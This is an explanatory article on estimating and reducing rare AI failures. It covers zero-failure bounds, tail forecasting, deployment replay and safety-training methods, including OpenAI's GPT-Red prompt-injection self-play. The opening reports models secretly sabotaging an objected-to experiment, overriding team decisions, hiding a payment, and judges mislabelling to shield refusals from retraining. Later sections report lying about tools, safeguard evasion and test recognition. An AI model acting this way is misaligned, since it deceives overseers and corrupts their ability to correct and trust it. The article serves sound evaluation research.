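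In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in about half of its runs. Almost none of the other models interfered secretly, but most of them, including every Claude model tested, sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and then told the team. In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy up records in a way that hides a suspicious payment. Most of the Claude models rarely or never hid the payment, while several models from other developers usually did.

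These rates can't be used to rank the models or predict what happens in real offices. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to suit particular models, so a low rate may only mean that nobody found the version that would make that model misbehave. The samples are also small, so a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, at the 95% confidence level.

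Claude models did worst in a scenario about judging other models. The researchers showed them transcripts in which an AI had refused a task on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had followed its operator's instructions. They told the Claude models that a truthful label would help train future models not to refuse in this way. All five Claude models tested gave the wrong label in most of their answers, and some explained in their reasoning that they wanted to protect the refusals. The error rate fell sharply when the researchers reversed the stated consequence but kept the transcripts and correct labels the same. A stricter definition of compliance and an option to decline each reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

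The transcripts concerned distress in AI systems and mass surveillance, which Claude models may respond to more strongly than other models do, so the comparison between developers isn't fair. But the change within each Claude model doesn't depend on that comparison. This change also matters for safety training because developers increasingly use models as judges to produce training labels. If a judge changes its labels to influence the next model, the training data will contain errors that more prompts won't fix.

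## How can rare failures be estimated before release?

Developers can estimate the rate of common failures by sending a chatbot test prompts and counting the bad answers. But a failure that happens once in a million prompts will almost never appear in a test of normal size, and a count of zero is consistent with a wide range of failure rates.

### What a clean test result proves

If a chatbot fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is very close to 3/n.

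| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a billion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |

A developer needs about 300,000 tests with no failures, or 474,000 with one, to show that a chatbot is 99.999% reliable, a standard engineers call "five nines". Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores hide this problem, because tightly bounding a rare failure rate takes a prohibitive number of answers.

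Counts of zero also make it hard to compare models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared a small model with a version fine-tuned to write more secure code. On one task, 2,000 answers from each model typically contained no insecure code, so the test couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. It had, but confirming this by counting took a few hundred thousand answers.

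A test that finds no failures can still be good evidence that a model has improved on one that fails often. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round an automatic safeguard, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 5% of the time. If every task gave Astra the opportunity, its rate is probably below one in 18,000. Even at that rate, which is far lower than 5%, an agent that ran a million tasks a day would try about 55 times a day. In September 2026 OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

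All these bounds assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. If the test leaves out some types of prompt, the bound must rise by their full share of deployment prompts, since the model might fail on all of them. If that share is 1%, 1,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 1.3%, and more tests of the same kind would reduce only the 0.3% that comes from the tested types.

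### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

A chatbot that refuses a prompt once might answer it harmfully one time in a hundred or one time in a billion, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish these cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer shows a given unwanted behaviour. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value among the many more prompts in deployment.

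Their main technique is the Gumbel-tail method, named after a distribution from the statistics of extreme values. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. In the upper tail of many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is close to a straight line. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then:

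$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q(n)+b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, calculates Q(n) for a larger n, and converts it back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print the solution with log n − b, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a follow-up, has log n + b.

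Here is an example with two measured points instead of ten:

| How rare the prompt is | −log p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in rarity divides −log p by 1.5. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failure, but the forecast for a deployment of 100,000 prompts includes a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in 60. With the wrong sign, log n − b, the forecast for the 1-in-10,000 prompt would be 99.4% instead of 0.2%.

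The same line gives the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every prompt once. In the example, this is roughly 10% for 100,000 prompts, several times the risk from the worst prompt alone, because many slightly less dangerous prompts add to it. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer.

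To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the maximum among 90,000, this share rose to 86%.

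The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. So the method is usually informative but occasionally very wrong. Underestimating the risk is the worse mistake for safety, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

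Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases.

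The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of prompts, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may use a model in new settings. Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, much less than the increase from a 1,000-prompt test to a week of ChatGPT traffic.

The forecast can fail even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a special kind with an elicitation probability of 50%. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the straight line will describe only the other prompts. A deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain about ten. In the example above, the forecast elicitation probability for the worst prompt would be 1.7%, while the actual probability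 would be 50%.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts on real prompts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They took WildChat prompts that a filter had marked as toxic, measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and forecast the highest such probability. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Random noise usually pushes these forecasts upwards, so it probably doesn't explain eleven underestimates. The forecasts were probably too low because the scores in the tail rise faster than a straight line, or because the small test sets lacked the worst kinds of prompt.

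Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that a forecast from a small set of prompts matches the highest scores in a large one, while blocking any change that would make the forecast accurate by raising a prompt's risk. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. But the training set has to contain the rare kinds of prompt, so the method probably won't help with a kind that nobody has collected.

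### Measuring very small probabilities

These forecasts need good estimates of elicitation probabilities, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured them by brute force for 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreaks. They sent each request once with the model always choosing its most likely next token, then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling.

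| Model | Requests answered harmfully on the single try | Answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single test would rate Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 as almost equally safe, but they differ greatly in the range of requests they will eventually answer. Some of the harmful answers may be mistakes by the automated judge, which had 10,000 chances to make one on every request. If the judge made mistakes equally often on every model's answers, Olmo's result implies that false alarms alone could account for at most about 18% of requests, so most of Llama's 74% would be real.

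Importance sampling gets similar estimates from fewer answers. The tester samples from a helper model that gives harmful answers much more often, then reduces the weight of each one to match how rarely the real chatbot would produce it. If π(y | x) is the chatbot's probability of answer y to prompt x, g(y | x) is the helper's, and h(x, y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is:

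$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{g(y_i\mid x)}\,h(x,y_i),\qquad y_i\sim g(\cdot\mid x)$$

Suppose the chatbot gives a particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and the helper gives it 1 time in 10. About 100 of the helper's 1,000 answers will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of a failure. Together they count as 0.1 of a failure, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives the right rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling 1,000 answers from the chatbot itself would produce no failures 90% of the time.

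Angell and colleagues matched their brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They left out requests for which brute force had found no failures, so the comparison doesn't check the smallest estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by counting failures.

The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a single test can mislead if the helper gives some harmful answer much less often than the chatbot does. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful answer A once in 100,000 tries and harmful answer B once in 10,000, while the helper gives A 10% of the time and B once in a million. In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 answers, B never appears and the estimate is about eleven times too low. In the remaining 0.1%, one B appears with a weight of 100 and the estimate jumps to about 10%.

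*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related way to extrapolate from a less safe model. One reader similarly objects that if the less safe model uses one insult more often but not another, the forecast covers only the first. Reichherzer and colleagues saw this problem in practice. Reweighting was more accurate for single lines of code, where failures took one form, than for whole functions. Whole functions failed in several ways that the less safe model didn't always reproduce, and the reweighted estimates were sometimes far off.

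For those cases, they instead measure how often a less safe version fails and how fast that rate changes as the model moves back towards the safe version, then extend the trend. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. Some of these failures were as rare as about 1 in 100,000, and each estimate used no more than about 1,000 graded answers. But this assumes that the trend continues, and they mostly tested insecure code, so the estimates may not be as accurate for harmful conversations. These methods also need the models' internal probabilities, which outside testers of a commercial chatbot usually don't have.

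The risk of a harmful answer also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the chatbot. Rewriting often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for the original and 19% for the most dangerous rewrite. The worst of 25 rewrites doesn't show a typical change, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Even an exact probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from users who phrase the same request differently.

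Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to accurately predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%. They split the rewrites at random, so almost every request must have had some of its 25 versions in both groups. The result therefore shows that a tester can forecast the effect of new wordings of known requests, but it isn't evidence about new requests.

### Replaying real conversations

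All the prompts in these experiments, apart from those in the WildChat test, came from benchmarks or language models. In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues start from real traffic:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another model grade the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
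4. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats and users who had opted out of training on their data. People may prefer Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects, so the sample probably has too few conversations about them.

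These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

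OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 over several releases, which is good for behaviour this rare. But the GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low in 8 of the 11 categories of harmful content, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed on the prompts in that category, so they couldn't predict a change in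 either direction.

The 92% figure is too optimistic because it covers only rates that changed a lot, and a developer can't know before release which rates those will be. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, predictions from deployment simulation were right in 20, and predictions from the difficult prompts were right in 16.

The forecasts also failed the main test that the researchers had registered in advance, which was whether deployment simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would equal the previous model's. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so the assumption of no change was hard to improve on. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8. It seems most useful as a warning that something has changed.

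Simulation gave better estimates than the difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results, so they don't treat this as confirmation. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though the forecasts were still blind because no one on the team had looked at the real rates yet.

The same grader scored the simulated and real replies. If it misses some harmful answers in both sets, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both rates are too low. The comparison therefore tests how well replay predicts the graded rate, not how accurate the grader is.

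### Prompt shift and imperfect replay

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic but presents the action as a web search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues separated the error caused by imperfect replay from the error caused by the change in prompts. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. This kept the prompts the same, so any difference from its actual failure rate came from the replay. To measure the second, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's users and from its own users, and compared the results. Imperfect replay caused most of the biggest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

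This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a replay system but can't control what users will send. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. But the result covers only successive versions of one product, a few months apart. They warn that it doesn't show forecasts would stay accurate after a large change in what a model can do, which might bring entirely new kinds of prompt.

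Failure rates changed from week to week even with the same model. In the typical category, they varied more while one model was in use than between successive models. This variation suggests that developers should replay the most recent conversations they have, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of it.

Replay might also miss faults that build up over many replies, because the new model writes only the next reply, as in DelusionEval. Simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts in early experiments. But Williams and colleagues don't report those results by category, so it could still have improved the forecast for emotional reliance, which was three times too low.

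Replay is harder when the model is an agent that can read files, run programs and send network requests, because an untested model with live tools could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. They then asked a model to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run. At first, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, that rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from random guessing.

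### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected from volunteers. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better, where chance is 50%. The comparison gives a rough measure of how much prompt shift reduces forecast accuracy, since the model and the grader stayed the same while the WildChat prompts were older and came from different people.

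A companion article by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examines five OpenAI models in more detail. It reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one in 100,000, but not to determine whether a new model fails twice as often as the last.

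The forecasts were worst for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times those in other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, so a few extreme cases probably account for it. It makes sense that WildChat is a poor basis for forecasting these categories, since its conversations are mostly short and very few resemble work with tools.

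Some kinds of misbehaviour are also difficult to recognise without the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't read. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning can show that the model is guessing. The average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations to provoke serious misconduct, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The match is surprising because few ordinary conversations offer a chance for serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday behaviour may predict behaviour in dangerous situations, or that common faults, such as agreeing to too much,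 may largely determine Petri's overall scores as well. If common faults explain the match, neither ranking is very informative about rare, serious failures. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured OpenAI's models.

### When a model recognises a test

Test prompts can differ from deployment prompts in ways a model detects, and the model may then behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues measured this detection in GPT-5.2 by giving complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asking it whether each was a test or real use.

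| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Staged tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |

Obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution", seemed to reveal which prompts were tests. This resembles the classifier test for prompt shift described earlier, except that the model being tested is the classifier. Real users whose conversations looked like tests were mostly trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

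The classification figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but they don't show that its reasoning includes this while it is answering. The reasoning figures are more direct evidence, but they miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down. On a broader measure, any reasoning about graders or oversight appeared in 62% of the scheming tests, 76% of the cheating tests and 0.12% of real use. Such reasoning also affected the model's decisions more often in these staged tests than in deployment simulation, according to the models that read it.

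A zero-failure result can be almost uninformative if the model recognises when it is being tested. In the worst case, a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 1,000 tests, only ten of them provide any evidence about its behaviour with real users, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 26%. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.2 is this strategic, but a developer who relies on staged tests has to argue that it isn't. That argument is largely unnecessary with replayed conversations.

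### Failures too rare to replay

Deployment simulation still counts failures in a sample, so the zero-failure bound applies to it. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, the same failure would happen about 1,800 times a week.

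New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than known kinds before anyone finds them, because no grader exists for them yet. Williams and colleagues designed their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations to detect any new kind of misalignment above a rate of roughly 0.003%, and it found none. That detection limit assumes the audit catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A new behaviour just below the limit could still occur about 500,000 times a week across all of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic.

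Developers can estimate rare failures by replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. For example, suppose a model fails in one of every 10 million conversations, and all the failures occur in a risky type of conversation that makes up 0.1% of traffic. The failure rate within that type is then one in 10,000. A developer who replays 500,000 such conversations will see about 50 failures, and multiplying the measured rate by 0.1% gives the overall rate. But if the failures occur in some other type of conversation, the developer will see none and may conclude that the model is safe.

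This would improve estimates for ordinary users but not for attackers, who keep changing their prompts until one works. OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming, partly because very rare failures are unlikely to appear in the sampled conversations.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs for a search to find every catastrophic failure. It proposes developing ways to estimate the probability of such a failure without first finding an input that causes one. Developers would then not need to guess which conversations are risky, but the article presents this as a research problem. The estimate would also still depend on the distribution of prompts the developer assumes.

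## Which changes to training carry safety over to new prompts?

A developer who knows the training prompts have gaps can add prompts, use the existing ones differently, train for the worst plausible mix of prompts, or teach the model principles that apply beyond the examples.

| Strategy | What changes | What the developer needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add prompts | The training set gains kinds of prompt it lacked | A source of new prompts and a way to judge the answers | Labelling, or computing power if models do the work |
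| Reorder the same prompts | The order and weight of existing examples | Correct labels | A small loss of general ability |
| Train for the worst nearby mix | Examples the model handles badly get more weight | Some examples of each difficult kind | Much worse results if the limit is too loose |
| Teach principles | The model learns rules and the reasons for them | Written rules, and examples that agree with them | Extra training text, which later training can override |

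### Adding prompts

Adding prompts of a missing kind lowers the coverage ratio directly, and repeated rounds of collection cover more of the rare types. In the earlier example, a random collection of 33,000 prompts missed about 3,600 of 5,000 rare types. Five such collections together would miss about 960, and ten would miss about 185. A single collection ten times as large would do as well as ten separate ones if traffic never changed, but separate rounds can follow changes in use and concentrate on prompts that the latest model handles badly.

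Each round still needs someone to find those prompts and judge the answers. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that collections of attacks from human red-teamers, language models and real incidents are too small, and that models trained on them quickly overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

Language models can write prompts in bulk, and the prompts are more realistic if the model starts from a real conversation or task and changes only the dangerous part. This keeps the long instructions, pasted documents and tool results that real prompts contain. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-Red, but started from its own training tasks instead of users' conversations.

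### Training an attacker and a defender together

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. It mainly writes prompt injections, which are pieces of text in a message, email or web page that try to override an agent's proper instructions. The attacker and several defenders learned at the same time, a method called self-play:

1. OpenAI picks a task and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result.
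2. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues the task with the final attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the task.
5. Both models learn from the result.

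As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones. In a smaller experiment, defenders trained this way improved faster and became more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It withheld some attacks, some datasets and all agentic coding from the training to test whether the training carried over to them.

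| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks, datasets and a field of work withheld from training | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from that competition | Resisted all of them |

The test in the first row is harder than it looks, because OpenAI trained on the weaker half of one group of attacks and tested on the stronger half. The training carried over to unfamiliar tasks, but it's less clear that it would carry over to an unfamiliar attacker. GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and many of the test attacks, and the human attackers wrote theirs before GPT-5.6 existed.

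There is also little evidence that resistance to prompt injections helps against jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks, and images. GPT-5.6 Sol's low refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, described earlier, does not suggest strong transfer, though OpenAI's choice of attacks may have lowered that rate.

GPT-Red's training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run.

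Smaller studies also favour self-play. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared a defender that trained alongside its attacker with one that trained against fixed attacks. It reports that self-play improved safety by a further 17.33% and also raised scores on ordinary instructions.

Self-play can still produce a narrow defence if the attacker keeps using the same few tricks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that training both the attacker and the defender with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, tended to reduce the variety of attacks. According to the paper, this may leave the defender weaker against unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI had the same problem when its attacker faced a single defender. Using many defenders with different weaknesses made the attacks more varied, and some attacks that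 beat one model failed against the others.

### Cleaning the labels

Adding new prompts won't help much if the labels don't train the model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check 92,840 pairs from two standard datasets for a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, and only 10,931 passed.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. In one example from Anthropic's data, the prompt was a request for a senator's home address, and the preferred answer began to help while the rejected one refused.

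Some of these labels are wrong only when a developer uses them as examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. PKU-SafeRLHF's labels can correctly pick the safer of two harmful answers, but such a pair contains no refusal for a model to learn from. Anthropic's labels often recorded helpfulness rather than safety.

Kumar and colleagues used the cleaned data for every method they compared, so their main results don't show how much the cleaning helped.

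### Teaching the easy examples first

Their method changes the order in which DPO sees the pairs. To score a pair's difficulty, they first let the untrained model answer the prompt. They convert that answer, ŷ, and the pair's safe and unsafe answers into embeddings, and calculate a margin:

$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{\text{safe}})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here e is an embedding, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are and is at most 1. If the model's own answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is easy. If the similarities are instead 0.4 and 0.7, the margin is −0.3 and the pair is hard.

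Training then goes through three stages:

1. Sort the pairs from easy to hard and divide them into three equal groups.
2. Train on the easiest group, starting with its easiest pairs and gradually admitting harder ones. After a fraction t of the stage, about the easiest √t of the group is eligible, so half the group is available after a quarter of the stage.
3. Make the resulting model the new reference policy, and repeat with the next group.

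They tested this on versions of three open models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, whose built-in refusals had been removed. The rates below are averages over the three models and three safety benchmarks. These are the benchmarks whose prompts the classifier in the earlier test could tell apart from the training prompts almost perfectly.

| Training method | Average harmful response rate |
|---|---|
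| None | 84.9% |
| Standard DPO, random order | 23.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Three stages with new references, random order within each | 19.1% |
| One stage, gradually admitting harder pairs | 13.9% |
| Three stages with new references, gradually admitting harder pairs | 9.9% |

Testing only on pairs from the training distribution would have missed most of this improvement, because the full method was at most 2.7 points more accurate than standard DPO on those pairs.

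The gains also held in harm categories that training covered thinly.

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful answers, standard DPO | Harmful answers, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
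| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| All categories under 5% of training | 14.0% | 38.6% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All other categories | 86.3% | 61.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

The method removed about 75% of harmful answers in the thinly covered categories and 73% elsewhere, so the relative gap between the two groups stayed about the same. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the improvement was largest in the thinly covered categories, at 22.2 percentage points compared with 12.1, but those categories also started with a higher rate of harmful answers.

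The training prompts also included some examples from each of these categories, though not many. Professional advice made up only 1.3% of the prompts, or roughly 100 examples. The experiment shows that a developer can get much more out of a few examples of a harm, but not what happens when training includes no examples of it.

### Why the order might matter

The new reference policies probably explain some of the gain. DPO updates the model less on a pair once the model has moved far enough from the reference in the right direction, and resetting the reference makes the updates larger again. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, training three times on the same reward and resetting the reference each time is equivalent to dividing β by three, so the model can move further from where it started. But resets without the gradual sampling reached only 19.1%, so they can't be the whole explanation.

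Gradual sampling also shows the model easier pairs more often. If d is a pair's rank within its group, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, the pair becomes eligible at about t = d², and its chance of being drawn after that is proportional to 1/√t. Over the whole stage, the model sees the pair 2(1 − d) times as often as the average pair, which is twice as often for the easiest pair and almost never for the hardest.

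Part of the benefit may therefore come from training less on the hardest pairs, some of which probably still have bad labels, rather than from the order of the pairs. Drawing pairs with the same weights but in a random order would help separate the two explanations.

The method also reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks across five kinds of attack from 37.4% to 20.9%. But it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and one of the three models lost 3.2 points on a test of common sense.

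In a test of Qwen3 models, the method's advantage over standard DPO grew with model size, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion, but the test used only one training run per setting. When applied to ordinary releases of the study's three main models, which already had safety training, the method had few harmful answers left to remove. It may therefore be most useful for developers training a model's safety from scratch.

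### Preparing for the worst nearby mix

Distributionally robust training tries to prepare a model for changes in the mix of prompts without knowing what the changes will be. Mandal and colleagues train the reward model against an imaginary opponent who can change the distribution of comparisons:

$$\min_r\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,D)\le\rho}\;-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim Q}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

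D is the training distribution, and Q is the distribution the opponent picks. TV, the total-variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. With ρ = 0.1, the opponent can move up to 10% of the total weight from the examples with the lowest loss to those with the highest. The developer trains the reward model on the reweighted examples.

Mandal and colleagues treat policy optimisation similarly. The opponent gives more weight to prompts on which the policy has a low reward after the KL penalty, and the policy is trained to do better on them. Their robust version of DPO replaces the difference in scores in the objective above with DPO's expression for it.

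This can help when training gives too little weight to one kind of prompt. For example, the reward model described earlier favors refusal based on alarming words and ignores harmful meaning. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 comparisons express harmful meaning in unfamiliar words. If the model's average loss is 0.69 on those and 0.018 on the rest, they contribute about 4% of the total loss. An opponent with ρ = 0.1 can raise their weight from 0.1% to 10.1%, which raises their share of the loss to about 81%.

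The effect is much weaker in practice, because the published algorithm reweights one small batch at a time. A batch of 32 has a 3% chance of containing any of the ten unusual comparisons. When a batch contains one, its weight rises from about 3% to about 13%, roughly a fourfold increase instead of a hundredfold one.

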